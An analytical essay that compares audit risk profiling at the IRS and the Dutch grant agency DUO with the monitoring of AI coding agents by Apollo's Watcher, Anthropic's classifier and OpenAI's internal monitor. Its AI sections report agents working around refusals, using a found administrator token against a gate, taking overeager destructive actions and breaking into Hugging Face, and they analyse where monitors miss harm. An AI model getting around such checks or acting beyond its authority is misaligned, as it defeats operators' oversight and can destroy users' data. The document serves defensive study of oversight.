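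TIGTA found that the IRS did not regularly review its models once they were in use. The German provision requires regular review, but not an outside reviewer or a published result. For taxes that the states administer on the federal government's behalf, the states' highest tax authorities set the details of these risk systems in agreement with the Federal Ministry of Finance. The same authorities can therefore design a risk system and judge whether it works, which falls short of independence as defined here.

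Section 88(5) also forbids publishing a system's details where this could endanger uniform and lawful taxation. The IRS follows a similar policy. It limited what Elzayn and colleagues could disclose about its selection methods, and long passages describing those methods are blacked out in the public version of TIGTA's report. These limits exist because people who know a cut-off can file just below it.

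Secrecy also protects bad rules, because taxpayers can't challenge a secret criterion and outsiders can't test whether it works or whom it burdens. The Dutch student-grant checks illustrate this danger. The US experience suggests that an agency can keep its rules from the public but show them to reviewers outside the unit that wrote them. Elzayn and colleagues, some of whom saw the confidential selection process, showed without publishing any thresholds that the choice of target mattered. TIGTA was likewise able to report that the IRS had not evaluated its models in use. The random sample needs much less secrecy, because a taxpayer who knows how it is drawn still can't arrange to be left out.

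## Student-grant checks in the Netherlands

From January 2012 to June 2023, Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), the agency that pays student grants in the Netherlands, used a risk profile to decide whom to investigate. It also drew random samples in 2014 and 2017, but only to estimate how common misuse was, and it never tested the profile against them. The education ministry hired the consultancy PwC after journalists reported that the checks fell mainly on students with a migration background, which in Dutch statistics means having at least one parent born abroad. PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024) then tested the profile against DUO's random samples.

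The checks concerned the higher grant for students who live away from their parents. This grant was up to about €2,000 a year higher than the grant for students living at home before 2015, and is about €2,300 higher now, so some students register at another address while still living at home. After press reports about this in 2009, the ministry and DUO developed the profile. The law also changed, so that from 2012 DUO only had to show that a student did not live at the registered address. It could then reclaim the extra grant and add a fine of up to half that amount for a first offence.

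### How the profile led to a home visit

DUO gave each student points for three characteristics and added them up:

- age, with more points for younger students;
- type of education, with the most points for vocational students, fewer for those at universities of applied sciences and the fewest for those at research universities;
- distance from the parents' address, with more points for students who lived closer.

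The profile used fixed rules and did not learn from results. An employee sorted the students by score and began a desk study of those near the top, looking at their housemates, the location of their school, any internship address and the floor area of their home. Some findings ruled out a visit, such as the student living in a shared student house, having a child or living with a partner. Other findings, such as an address not meant for housing, counted in favour of a visit. The instructions listed these criteria but did not explain how to weigh them, and PwC concluded that nobody could reproduce the selection.

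External inspectors then visited the student, looked at the room and belongings, and sent DUO a report with their advice. If they could not visit, they could question witnesses instead. A DUO employee made the final decision. In 2017 the profile excluded 98% of students from further checks, 36% of the rest received a home visit after a desk study, and DUO found misuse in about 40% of the visits. Out of every 10,000 students, about 200 went through a desk study, 72 received a visit and 29 lost the higher grant. DUO made about 24,000 visits from 2012 to 2022.

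### Testing the profile on the random samples

The random samples included students the profile would not have selected. For each student, PwC could compare the result of the check with how the profile and the desk study had treated that student. DUO had no data on students' migration background, so PwC also compared neighbourhoods. About a quarter of the students lived in neighbourhoods where at least 40% of residents had a migration background.

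| Result in the random samples | All students | Neighbourhoods with at least 40% of residents with a migration background | Other neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers whom the profile did not flag | 74% | about 9 in 10 | about 5 in 10 |
| Honest students whom the profile flagged | 24% | no disproportionate difference | no disproportionate difference |
| Honest students whom the desk study sent on to a visit | 69% | 86% | 63% |

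The profile flagged 26% of the misusers and 24% of the honest students, so it did little better than flagging a quarter of all students by lot. Suppose that 5% of students misuse the grant. Among the students whom the profile flags, the share would be

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.26}{0.05 \times 0.26 + 0.95 \times 0.24} \approx 5.4\%$$

This result is less certain than it looks. PwC reports a p-value of 0.04 for the difference between nine in ten and five in ten, which suggests the samples contained a few dozen misusers at most. The test also seems to cover everyone in a raised risk category, about a quarter of students. DUO investigated only about 2% in 2017, and misuse may have been more common at the very top of the ranking.

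The process as a whole probably found more misuse than random selection would have. DUO and ministry staff told PwC that misuse was much rarer in the random samples than in the targeted checks, and they took this as a sign that the checks worked. But the comparison can't show whether the profile, the top of its ranking or the desk study was responsible for the difference. It also doesn't show how many misusers the process missed, or which honest students it sent inspectors to. The random samples could have helped answer both of these questions from 2014 onwards.

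Misuse did seem to turn up in neighbourhoods with many residents with a migration background, but this does not clearly justify visiting them more often, because the profile missed most of the misusers there and the desk study sent on more of the honest students. The outcomes may also be skewed. In 2013, DUO's own team noted "a certain bias" in the external inspectors' reports. Drawing students at random does not correct for inspectors who judge some students more harshly than others.

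### Whom the checks singled out

To measure bias in the regular checks, PwC used a rule of thumb that US government agencies have applied to selection procedures since 1978. It compares the chance of selection in the two kinds of neighbourhood:

$$\frac{P(\text{selected} \mid \text{less than 40\% with a migration background})}{P(\text{selected} \mid \text{40\% or more})}$$

A ratio below 0.8 counts as a disproportionate disadvantage for the second group. In 2017, 40% of the students whom the desk study selected for a visit lived in these neighbourhoods, against 31% of those it dropped. Those figures imply that the desk study selected about 42% of the students from these neighbourhoods and 33% of the others, a ratio of 0.78. The desk study failed the test in every year that PwC examined. The profile failed it in 2014, 2017 and 2022, and the decision after the visit failed it only in 2014.

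Origin is not one of the three criteria, but each criterion can disadvantage some groups. Students with a migration background are more common in vocational education than at research universities. When children of Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch parents leave home, they also tend to live much closer to their parents than other students do. The desk study widened the gap by exempting student houses, where residents often choose their new housemates and where students without a migration background are overrepresented.

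Neighbourhood is only a rough proxy for a person's background, and mixing the groups in this way tends to understate the gap between them, as it did in the US study of racial disparity in tax audits. Algorithm Audit, a foundation that DUO had hired for its own review, later obtained better data from Statistics Netherlands, which supplied aggregate figures on the migration background of more than 300,000 students from 2014 to 2022. Algorithm Audit's *DUO CUB bias analysis indirect discrimination* found that the process as a whole was biased against students with a non-European migration background. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, told parliament that the bias seemed "even more pronounced than we thought", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). PwC had found little sign of bias in the home visits, but the education ministry's *Beantwoording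 Kamervragen van het lid Soepboer (NSC)* reported that the bias seemed to extend to that stage too.

Bias here means that the mix of students checked differed significantly from the mix among all grant recipients. It does not imply that anyone at DUO selected these groups on purpose, as the minister explained in an answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

Auditors often can't get data on origin. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) tested a tool for that situation on DUO's profile. The tool looks for groups of students with unusual risk scores without data on anyone's background. Applied to more than 250,000 students, it highlighted the disparities that the other data had already shown. Such a tool can indicate where to look for bias, but because it uses only the scores, it can't show how much misuse the profile missed.

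### Why DUO did not find this itself

In February 2010, while they were still developing the profile, the ministry and DUO learned that it mostly selected vocational students with surnames that did not sound Dutch. In June, a handover document listed the apparently higher rate of misuse in minority groups as a risk, giving students of Moroccan descent as an example. The next version omitted the passage, and the ministry's progress reports to parliament never mentioned the matter.

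Once the checks were running, a small team did the desk studies, chose whom to visit, decided whether to withdraw the grant and set the fines, with at most limited internal control. DUO's annual reports to the ministry, which stopped after 2017, mainly covered costs, money recovered and the share of visited students who lost the higher grant. Although that share fell over the years, DUO saw no need to change the profile. The ministry assumed that the checks were going well because it had not heard otherwise.

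In 2022, after the government had acknowledged institutional racism at the tax authority, the education minister asked DUO how it selected people for checks. DUO replied that it saw no sign of criteria derived from nationality, but that an organisation has difficulty judging its own unconscious bias. It proposed a third-party study. PwC found no evidence that this study took place. The journalists published their reports in June 2023.

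### Apology, refunds and damages

DUO stopped using the profile that month and switched to random checks. On 1 March 2024 the cabinet apologised. It had found indirect discrimination but no direct discrimination, meaning that DUO had not selected students by origin. Computable, a technology publication, reported that the Dutch data protection authority also found indirect discrimination. The authority found no objective justification for the criteria and ruled the processing of students' data unlawful.

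The next cabinet began to refund all the fines and reclaimed grants. In April 2026 the education minister, Rianne Letschert, added a damages scheme, described in Punt's *Door DUO gediscrimineerde studenten krijgen schadevergoeding tot 2.000 euro* (2026). About 10,000 people whom DUO fined or ordered to repay can get €2,000 each. Another 12,000 who had a visit without financial consequences can get €500. People who think they lost more can ask for an individual assessment, so the scheme may run until 2030.

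The government has also said that things went wrong in the pilots of 2009 to 2012, when inspectors visited about 4,000 students. DUO has poor records of these students, so those affected must come forward themselves. The government has set aside €80 million for the whole scheme, half of it for administration. If everyone in the two main groups accepts the fixed sum, those payments will total about €26 million.

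Students who did misuse the grant are also eligible, because DUO's faulty selection meant that it obtained the evidence against them unlawfully. Any estimate of what a risk profile saves should include the chance that decisions based on it will be reversed, but DUO counted only the direct returns and an estimated deterrent effect in its financial reports.

### Drawing a random sample before launch

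In *Random Sample as a Pre-pilot Evaluation of Benefits and Risks*, Vethman, Schaaphok and colleagues argue that public bodies should test a risk model on a random sample before using it on anyone, even in a pilot. In their example, a fictional welfare office selects 100 recipients purely by lot, and inspectors check them in the usual way. Afterwards, the office asks other inspectors which of the 100 they would have chosen and looks up which ones the model would have given a high score. It can then count the cases of fraud that each method would have caught or missed, and the honest people each would have singled out.

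The researchers give several reasons for doing this first. Records of past inspections carry the selection bias that the IRS tries to avoid with random audits. Some fairness tests need the true rate of fraud in each group, which targeted inspections can't provide. The comparison also tests the existing method, which matters because inspectors may overrate their own intuition. Checking people at random can also show that the model has the wrong target, for instance because it treats people who misunderstood a complicated rule the same as people who cheated on purpose.

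DUO's own pilot had that selection bias. In 2010, investigators visited about 80 addresses that DUO had chosen with the profile, and DUO then used the results to refine the profile. A random sample of 80 addresses would also have included students with low scores.

Still, 80 or 100 visits are too few for a precise answer. If one recipient in ten commits fraud, a sample of 100 contains about ten cases. If a model misses seven of them, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Vethman and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is worse for small minority groups. A sample of this size might show that a model is nearly useless, but it can't show that a model is fair.

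A larger random sample means more visits to students who have given no cause for suspicion, and an inspector who asks to see a student's bedroom is intrusive however the agency chose the address. Estimating a profile's miss rate to within ten percentage points takes a sample with about 100 misusers. If 5% of students misuse the grant, as assumed above, inspectors would have to visit 2,000 students at random to find that many, and 1,900 of them would be honest. A good test could therefore take up half of the 4,000 visits a year that DUO originally planned. Targeted checks that uncover misuse in 40% of visits, as DUO's did in 2017, would find 100 misusers in 250 visits and disturb 150 honest students.

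Vethman and colleagues assume that a random check is less of a burden than one prompted by a model or an inspector's hunch, because it does not single anyone out. They offer no evidence for this, and they accept that people who distrust the government may doubt that the selection was random. They also warn that inspectors may do random checks less thoroughly. An agency could reduce that risk by mixing random and targeted cases without telling inspectors which is which.

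The burden of random checks is a good reason to keep samples small and infrequent, and to use lighter checks where they can settle the question, but it is a weaker reason to have no random checks at all. Targeted checks also disturbed many honest people. About 12,000 students received visits that had no financial consequences, and DUO had not shown that its profile justified them. Random checks had already taken place in 2014 and 2017, so comparing their results with the profile would have required no extra visits.

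DUO's 24,000 visits between 2012 and 2022 left out students the profile ranked low, so the visits could not have replaced that comparison. Their results also could not show which students the process singled out, because that required comparing the selected students with everyone else who received the grant.

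## How watchers check company agents against rules and baselines

DUO could visit only a small share of students. It used a profile to choose which ones, and nobody checked the rest. A company's software agents act through the company's own systems, where a watcher can examine every action before it takes effect. The watcher's harder task is to pick out the few harmful actions from an enormous number of ordinary ones.

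Gartner (2025), a research firm that advises companies on technology, calls these watchers "guardian agents". It describes three types: reviewers check what an AI system produces, monitors track what agents do so that someone can follow up, and protectors change or block actions as they happen. In June 2025 Gartner predicted that guardian agents would make up at least 10% to 15% of the market for AI agents by 2030. The market is still small. Gartner's February 2026 guide to it described most deployments as prototypes or pilots, according to an article by the software vendor Orchid Security in The Hacker News. IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026) reported Gartner's estimate that businesses spend less than 1% of their agent budgets on guardian agents.

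### One deletion, from request to verdict

Suppose an employee of an online shop asks its support agent to remove the test accounts from the customer database. The agent proposes a command that deletes every account without an order in the past year. This would delete the test accounts, but also the accounts of 4,000 real customers.

The watcher first needs a record of the employee's request, the exact command, the login it would use and the database it would change. Companies can collect such records at a gateway that all agent traffic passes through. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) describes this arrangement, in which the networking company Tailscale supplies the gateway and Apollo's monitoring product, Watcher, analyses the logs.

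Watcher Live is the part of Watcher that can block actions. According to Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, it works with Claude Code and with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and developers can connect it to other agents. Watcher Live first applies fixed rules. Read-only actions pass by default, and a company can add text patterns that approve or deny other actions. In Apollo's own traffic, the rules settle 55% of actions without a language model. The shop could add a rule denying any bulk deletion in the live customer database.

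An agent can't get past a fixed rule through persuasion or borrowed authority. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes an experiment in which a fixed-rule gate blocked a coding agent seven times from using a destructive administrative function. The agent had tried every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The experiment was inconclusive by its preset criteria, so it illustrates how such a gate works but doesn't measure how much harm one prevents.

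Rules fail when the text of a command doesn't reveal its effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files. The command calls a file that differs between projects, so in one project it deletes only the old build files, and in another it deletes the source code and its history. The shop's rule fails in the same way if the agent runs a script named "cleanup" that contains the deletion.

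A baseline can catch actions that no rule anticipated. The watcher records how the agent normally behaves and measures how far a new action departs from it, for example with

$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $x$ is the new value, $\mu$ the usual average and $\sigma$ the usual spread. If the agent deletes 12 accounts on an average day, with a standard deviation of 4, a deletion of more than 4,000 is about 1,000 standard deviations above normal. The watcher has to count the matching accounts before the command runs, since the command itself doesn't contain the number. But if the agent deletes a single account that belongs to the wrong customer, the count looks perfectly normal.

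Unusual behaviour can also be harmless. In a test in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026), a behaviour monitor treated 60 or more requests a minute from one source as abnormal. The test program sent about 250 samples a second, so the monitor flagged harmless samples as well. A seasonal sale could similarly push a refund agent's activity above its baseline and cause false alarms.

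Watcher Live checks actions in three stages, none of which uses a statistical baseline. The first stage applies rules. A fast, cheap model then scores the remaining actions for severity and passes about 6% of all actions to a stronger model, which makes the final decision. Both models use a scale from 1 to 10 and consider whether the user authorised the action, whom it affects, whether it is reversible and whether it weakens future oversight.

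| Severity | Examples from Apollo's scale | Apollo's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Ordinary edits; disabling an unreliable test in a local run | Never block |
| 4–6 | Reading a password file without need; breaking colleagues' builds until someone reverts a change | Block only under strict settings |
| 7–8 | Overwriting a shared code history; creating an unmonitored agent with broad permissions | Block even under permissive settings |
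| 9–10 | Sending money or destroying live data beyond recovery without clear authorisation; exposing the company's secrets on a large scale | Always block |

The default setting blocks actions that score 6 or higher. If the shop has no backup, the deletion would score 9, and the watcher should block it. A needless look at a password file would score 5 and go through. Because a refund agent's job is to send money, the score depends almost entirely on whether the refund is authorised. The company therefore has to spell out which refunds the agent may make.

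Context helps a model distinguish "remove the test accounts" from "remove all inactive accounts", but it may include the agent's justifications for its actions. Anthropic therefore removes the agent's prose and command results before its classifier judges an action. In Anthropic's tests on overeager actions, the classifier performed worse when these were included. But Apollo Research found that its monitor performed worse without the agent's messages, while removing command results reduced accuracy only slightly and saved a lot of money. The companies used different models, instructions and test cases, so these results aren't enough to decide what a watcher should read.

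If the watcher blocks the deletion, it can give the agent the reason and let it try again, perhaps by listing the test accounts and deleting only those. Apollo lets customers choose, for each type of action, whether Watcher blocks it automatically or asks the user. Claude Code returns a refusal to the agent but brings in a person after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. If no person is available, it ends the session.

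### Why most flags are false

Apollo Research claims that Watcher catches 93% of high-severity failures and raises false alarms on fewer than 1% of benign tool calls, which are the single steps an agent takes, such as running a command. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000,000 calls, of which 100 are severe failures. The watcher catches 93 of them. If it also flags 1% of the other 999,900 calls, the share of flags that are real is

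$$\frac{93}{93+9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

Reviewers who opened the flags in order of arrival would read about 108 for each real failure. At five minutes a flag, the whole pile would take 840 hours. The false alarm rate matters far more here than the last few points of detection:

| False alarm rate | False alarms per million calls | Share of flags that are real, with 93 failures caught |
|---|---|---|
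| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.4% | about 4,000 | 2.3% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 8.5% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 48% |

Watcher's real false-alarm rate is probably well below 1%. Apollo reports that Watcher blocks fewer than 1 in 1,000 actions in day-to-day traffic, and that the default version blocked no benign calls in testing. But the test set contained only 1,965 calls of all severities. Even if all of them were benign, by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 0.15%, or 1,500 false alarms per million calls.

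Anthropic reports that the classifier refused at least one call in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. In Anthropic's own tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real calls. At that rate, a session of 26 calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one false refusal, even if the agent did nothing wrong. Someone would have to audit the refusals at Gusto to know how many were justified.

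After a false refusal, the agent usually just retries, which takes up no one's time. The order of the flags sent to people matters because reviewers have limited time and are prone to alert fatigue. Suppose they can read 500 of the 10,000 flags, and the 500 with the highest severity scores include 80 of the 93 real failures. About one in six of the flags they read would then be real, whereas 500 flags read in order of arrival would include only four or five real failures. Reviewers should still open a few low-ranked flags at random, for the same reason that tax agencies audit some returns that don't look suspicious.

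A ranking like this depends on the model that assigns the scores. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compared 16 models on 2,904 coding sessions into which Apollo had inserted failures. In one session, an agent assigned only to fix a bug ran a full production process and made changes to live data that were hard to undo. Apollo's reference score for this session was 8, but the models it describes scored it from 2 to 7. With a threshold of 6, some of those scores would have let the agent continue.

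A model that scores every failure too low can still rank them well, but a fixed threshold works only if the scores themselves are right. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that gave the 2, is also the final judge in Lite, the cheaper version of Watcher Live. Apollo's study had advised against using it as a single judge, but that advice was about scoring whole sessions afterward. For single actions, Apollo reports that Lite catches 88.4% of high-severity failures.

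### Tests by sellers and outsiders

Apollo Research measured the 93% on synthetic failures that it inserted into real sessions. A researcher labelled more than 100 attack steps by hand, and Apollo then used language models to label more cases. It also tuned the models, context and thresholds on its own evaluations, which tends to make the final figures better than they would be on new cases. Both headline figures exclude severities 4 to 7, where the line between acceptable and harmful is hardest to draw.

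Anthropic reports that its own classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had been overeager. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. For example, the user might have asked the agent to "clean up" a code change without agreeing to overwrite its history, or might have approved a similar action earlier but not this one.

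*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same product independently. According to BestHub's summary of the study, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the tasks were deliberately vague about what the user had authorised. The product missed 115 of the 142 actions that went beyond the agent's authority, or 81%, and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones. This is compatible with Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks concentrated on the judgement that is hardest for the classifier. Some of the misses were harmful edits that never reached the classifier, because Claude Code lets agents edit files inside a project without going through it. Among the actions that did reach it, the miss rate was 70%.

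Wu and colleagues compared several watchers on tasks in which the harm was hidden inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks was paired with a safe one that had the same request and command. The dangerous tasks ended in harm 72% of the time without a watcher, 70% with a rule-based checker, and 63% with Claude Code's watcher. In one task, the user asked for a database migration, and the tool carried it out but also dropped three tables. Claude Code's watcher allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested.

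Caper, the researchers' own system, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, lists what changed and gives the list to a language model. If the model rejects the changes, Caper restores the earlier state. In the migration task, the database shrank from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough evidence to block the command. The share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell to 8%, and Caper blocked only 1% of the safe twins. When the same model had to decide without the list, it blocked 62% of the safe twins.

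Wu and colleagues are independent of Anthropic but have an interest in their own system's success. They also ran Claude Code's watcher with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the 63% doesn't measure the product as Anthropic ships it. Their result is still strong evidence that a watcher needs to see effects as well as commands. A trial run of the shop's deletion would show that thousands of customers had disappeared. A trial run would work less well for a refund, because restoring a copy of the workspace can't recall a payment. The watcher would have to intercept the payment request and judge it before the money leaves.

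### Every action cheaply, or a sample in depth

Apollo Research estimates that Watcher Live adds 3% to 5% to the cost of running an agent and 6% to 8% to the time. Lite adds 1% to 3% to the cost but 8% to 12% to the time. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Caper's model calls cost about 2 cents per task, and a typical approval took 3.2 seconds.

Grading a whole session afterwards costs between 4 and 89 cents, depending on the models, by Apollo Research's estimates. The most expensive of its recommended options averages the scores of three strong models from different companies, partly because related models tend to make the same errors. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a month at $5 each. The options would then cost roughly as follows:

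| Method | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Watcher Live on every action | $1,500–$2,500 |
| One cheap model grades every session | $400 |
| Three strong models grade every session | $8,900 |
| Three strong models grade a random tenth of sessions | $890 |

At these prices, many companies could afford to have a model check everything. Delay limits whole-session grading more than price does, because a grade that arrives an hour later can't stop a deletion or a payment. Grading a random tenth of sessions is more useful for estimating what the live watcher misses, and human reviewers can then check some of the grades.

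Apollo divides the work by how fast the harm occurs and how hard it is to reverse. A watcher has to act immediately to stop private data from leaving the company. A security flaw in new code can wait for the review before the code is merged, and a slower, more capable model can check whether an agent exaggerated its results. By the same principle, the shop would block bulk deletions and large refunds in real time, and review the tone and accuracy of the agent's messages later.

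### When normal behaviour moves

A watcher that judges one action at a time can miss harm that builds up slowly. Apollo Research labels actions scored 2 or 3 on its severity scale "drift" and never blocks them. That is sensible for one unnecessary edit, but a hundred can take a project far from what the user asked for. Apollo partly addresses this by telling its models to raise the score when an action suggests that the agent is no longer following the user's intent. This still depends on at least one action showing a recognisable sign of drift.

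Baselines that update themselves have a related weakness, because they adjust to gradual changes. Suppose the shop's agent pays an average refund of $50, and the watcher raises an alarm when a day's average is 30% above the average of the previous 30 days. The average refund then rises by 0.5% a day, perhaps because customers have learned which complaints work. Each day's average is only about 8% above the baseline, so the alarm never sounds, even though the average refund is over $300 after a year.

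A baseline fixed before the drift began would have triggered an alarm after 53 days, when the average passed $65. But fixed baselines cause more false alarms, since prices rise and the shop may start selling more expensive goods. The shop could keep both kinds of baseline and require someone outside the support team to approve each change to the fixed one. An absolute limit on refunds and a few random audits would also help, because neither depends on what has recently been normal.

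The watcher's rules can also drift. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and that this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules allowed almost any command. Claude Code now suspends such broad rules while its classifier is on, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

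Apollo plans versions of Watcher that learn an organisation's preferences and correct their own false alarms, which could reduce useless flags. But if users approve nearly everything, a watcher trained on their approvals could learn to accept whatever the agents usually do. Apollo could limit this risk by testing each update on the same set of harmful actions, regardless of what users have approved.

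### Who controls the watcher

Gartner argues that companies will need watchers that do not belong to any one provider of agents. An agent may start on one company's platform, call a second company's tool and hand part of the task to an agent on a third. In the passages of the February 2026 guide that The Hacker News quotes, Gartner calls for a "neutral, trusted guardian agent layer" across all providers. Orchid Security, which wrote the article, sells products for this purpose, but the coverage problem is real. The article lists gaps in several designs:

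- a platform that gathers logs often only observes and can't stop an action;
- a gateway misses any traffic that goes around it;
- a module built into one agent platform doesn't cover agents on other platforms;
- a watcher in the software that coordinates agents works only if all the agents run through it.

A separate supplier also has less reason than the agent's vendor to play down the agent's faults, but that doesn't make it fully independent. By default, Watcher Live uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents it often checks, although customers can choose others. Apollo Research has also run pilots with both companies to test their watchers. The customer buys and configures the product, so the team that runs the agent can have full control over a watcher that is independent of the agent's vendor.

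With Watcher, an administrator or security team can set rules for each part of the organisation and roll them out to everyone. Administrators of Claude Code can set a default mode, turn the classifier off or add actions that the classifier must never approve, even if a user asks. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that settings files inside a project can't turn on the classifier mode or the mode that skips permission checks. Agents edit project files, so without this restriction an agent could change its own permissions and control the system that checks it.

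The watcher's records need the same protection. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, the gate logged the agent's blocked attempt, but the service the agent tried to reach had no record of it because the request never arrived. Anyone able to delete the gate's log could have removed the main independent record of the attempt. IT Brew reported that Gartner recommends "immutable, timestamped logs" of the guardian agents themselves. Apollo lets customers keep agent logs on their own machines, which protects confidential data, but the customer must then ensure that the team under review can't edit them.

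An addendum to the AI technical standard from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires government agencies to continuously monitor individual agents and how they interact with their environment. It suggests checking for goal drift, unexpected patterns, misuse of tools and corrupted memory. It also suggests checking whether agents stay within their permitted scope, which might, for example, exclude deleting emails, audit logs or datasets. Agencies should also set up a "control tower", a central system that shows which agents are running, what they do and what they cost.

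These provisions specify what to watch in more detail than who should watch it. System owners and business teams may use the control tower alongside governance staff, but the provisions don't specify who may change its rules or erase its records. They also suggest dividing monitoring tasks to prevent overlap. This saves work, but some overlap is useful when one checker can catch what another misses.

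Separate oversight units can be too slow for agents. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials at six agencies. The agencies' data protection and security units had considerable independence and could veto projects, but they usually got involved only when a project started or changed. Some officials reduced the scope of their projects before showing them to these units. The researchers conclude that agents need continuous oversight, and that much of it must move to the departments that use them while some remains central.

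This would give daily checks to people who understand the work but also gain most when the agent runs without interruption. An agency could let the department handle ordinary flags while a separate unit controls the thresholds, the fixed baseline, the logs and the random audits.

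## OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents in 2026

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT and Codex, builds both its agents and the system that monitors them, and it employs the people who read the system's alerts. Its staff use coding agents on internal systems, including the documentation and code behind the company's safeguards, so an agent could study the checks on its work or try to change them. OpenAI described the monitoring system publicly in March 2026. In July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, from a part of OpenAI where the monitoring system was not running.

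### What the watcher reads

The March version of the monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that the monitor read the whole session: the user's and developer's messages, the agent's replies, its tool calls and their results. It also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

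OpenAI's watcher reviewed sessions only after they ended, so it couldn't block an action as Apollo's Watcher Live can. Within 30 minutes, it finished its review, gave suspicious sessions a category and a severity level, and alerted staff. The Safety Oversight team and the Security Incident Response and Investigation team examined the cases it escalated. OpenAI said a shorter delay would make the system more useful for security and might eventually allow it to check actions before agents take them.

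OpenAI's monitoring system reviewed tens of millions of agent sessions over five months. OpenAI claims that it covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The sessions it missed were mainly in bespoke or local setups. About 1,000 sessions raised moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious conduct such as coherent scheming, where an agent pursues a hidden aim of its own.

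Some of the alerts led to fixes. In one session, an agent that had been refused access tried several ways around the restriction before it settled on a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged these attempts and rewrote them. Similar incidents became rarer but did not stop.

### What a thousand alerts leave unknown

The number of alerts depends on how often agents misbehave and on how often the watcher notices. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 alerts were real misconduct and the rest were tests or false alarms. The true number of cases is then

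$$\text{true cases} = \frac{300}{\text{share of cases the watcher catches}}$$

OpenAI would have seen the same alerts whether there were about 333 cases and the monitor caught 90% of them, or 3,000 cases and it caught 10%.

The absence of top-level alerts is just as ambiguous. If five scheming sessions had occurred, a watcher with a 50% chance of catching each would have missed all five about 3% of the time, and one with a 10% chance would have missed all five 59% of the time. These figures assume that the misses are independent. If all five agents hid their aims in a way that the watcher can't recognise, it would miss them all, however many sessions it read.

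Only a check of sessions that raised no alert can show how much misconduct the monitor misses. Suppose there were 20 million sessions and staff read 3,000 of the unflagged ones at random without finding a problem. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of sessions, or 20,000, could still contain misconduct. Lowering that limit to 1,000 would require reading 60,000 sessions without finding a problem, which would take 10,000 hours at ten minutes each. A modest random sample would therefore reveal only large failures by the monitor, which the alert count can't reveal.

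IT Brief mentions no such sample in its account of the March disclosure. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much the watcher missed in real traffic and needed more targeted tests. In one existing test, where an agent tries to sabotage a code change, the watcher caught every case, but OpenAI noted that this test was easier than real use in several ways.

OpenAI also reported that the watcher had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. Employee reports are a second source to compare against, and they would give an estimate of the miss rate if employees noticed misconduct at random. But employees tend to notice obvious misconduct, such as a deleted file, which is probably also the easiest kind for the watcher to detect. The result is also hard to weigh without the number of reports. If there were ten and the watcher flagged all of them, its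 miss rate could still be about 26%, even if the reports were a random sample.

Random checks reduce privacy. OpenAI argues that showing reviewers only the sessions that look problematic limits how much of their colleagues' work they read. Reading a few thousand random sessions out of 20 million would weaken that protection very little, and far less than a home visit reduces a student's privacy.

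By October, OpenAI did use a random sample, though for a narrower purpose. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a system with several layers. The first uses activation probes, small classifiers that detect patterns in a model's internal activity rather than in its words. OpenAI sends everything the probes flag to a reviewing model, along with a random 5% of what they don't flag. Each problem found in that sample represents about 20 in all the unflagged activity, so OpenAI can estimate how many problems the probes miss.

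OpenAI can't use the 5% random sample to estimate what the reviewing model misses, because that model also judges the sample. The sample also doesn't cover the coding sessions in the March figures, because internal Codex traffic skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewing model.

### An OpenAI model judging OpenAI agents

Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, has defended using the company's most powerful models to monitor its agents. He agrees that a monitor might collude with the agents it checks and that OpenAI needs to measure this. But most of the misconduct OpenAI sees comes from agents obsessed with completing a task, or with seeming to have completed it, and such an agent has no obvious reason to protect another. Williams also said that several monitors, including older models, check every session, and that OpenAI should keep doing this.

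How much the older models add depends on whether they miss the same cases. If two watchers each miss a share $p$ of bad sessions, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

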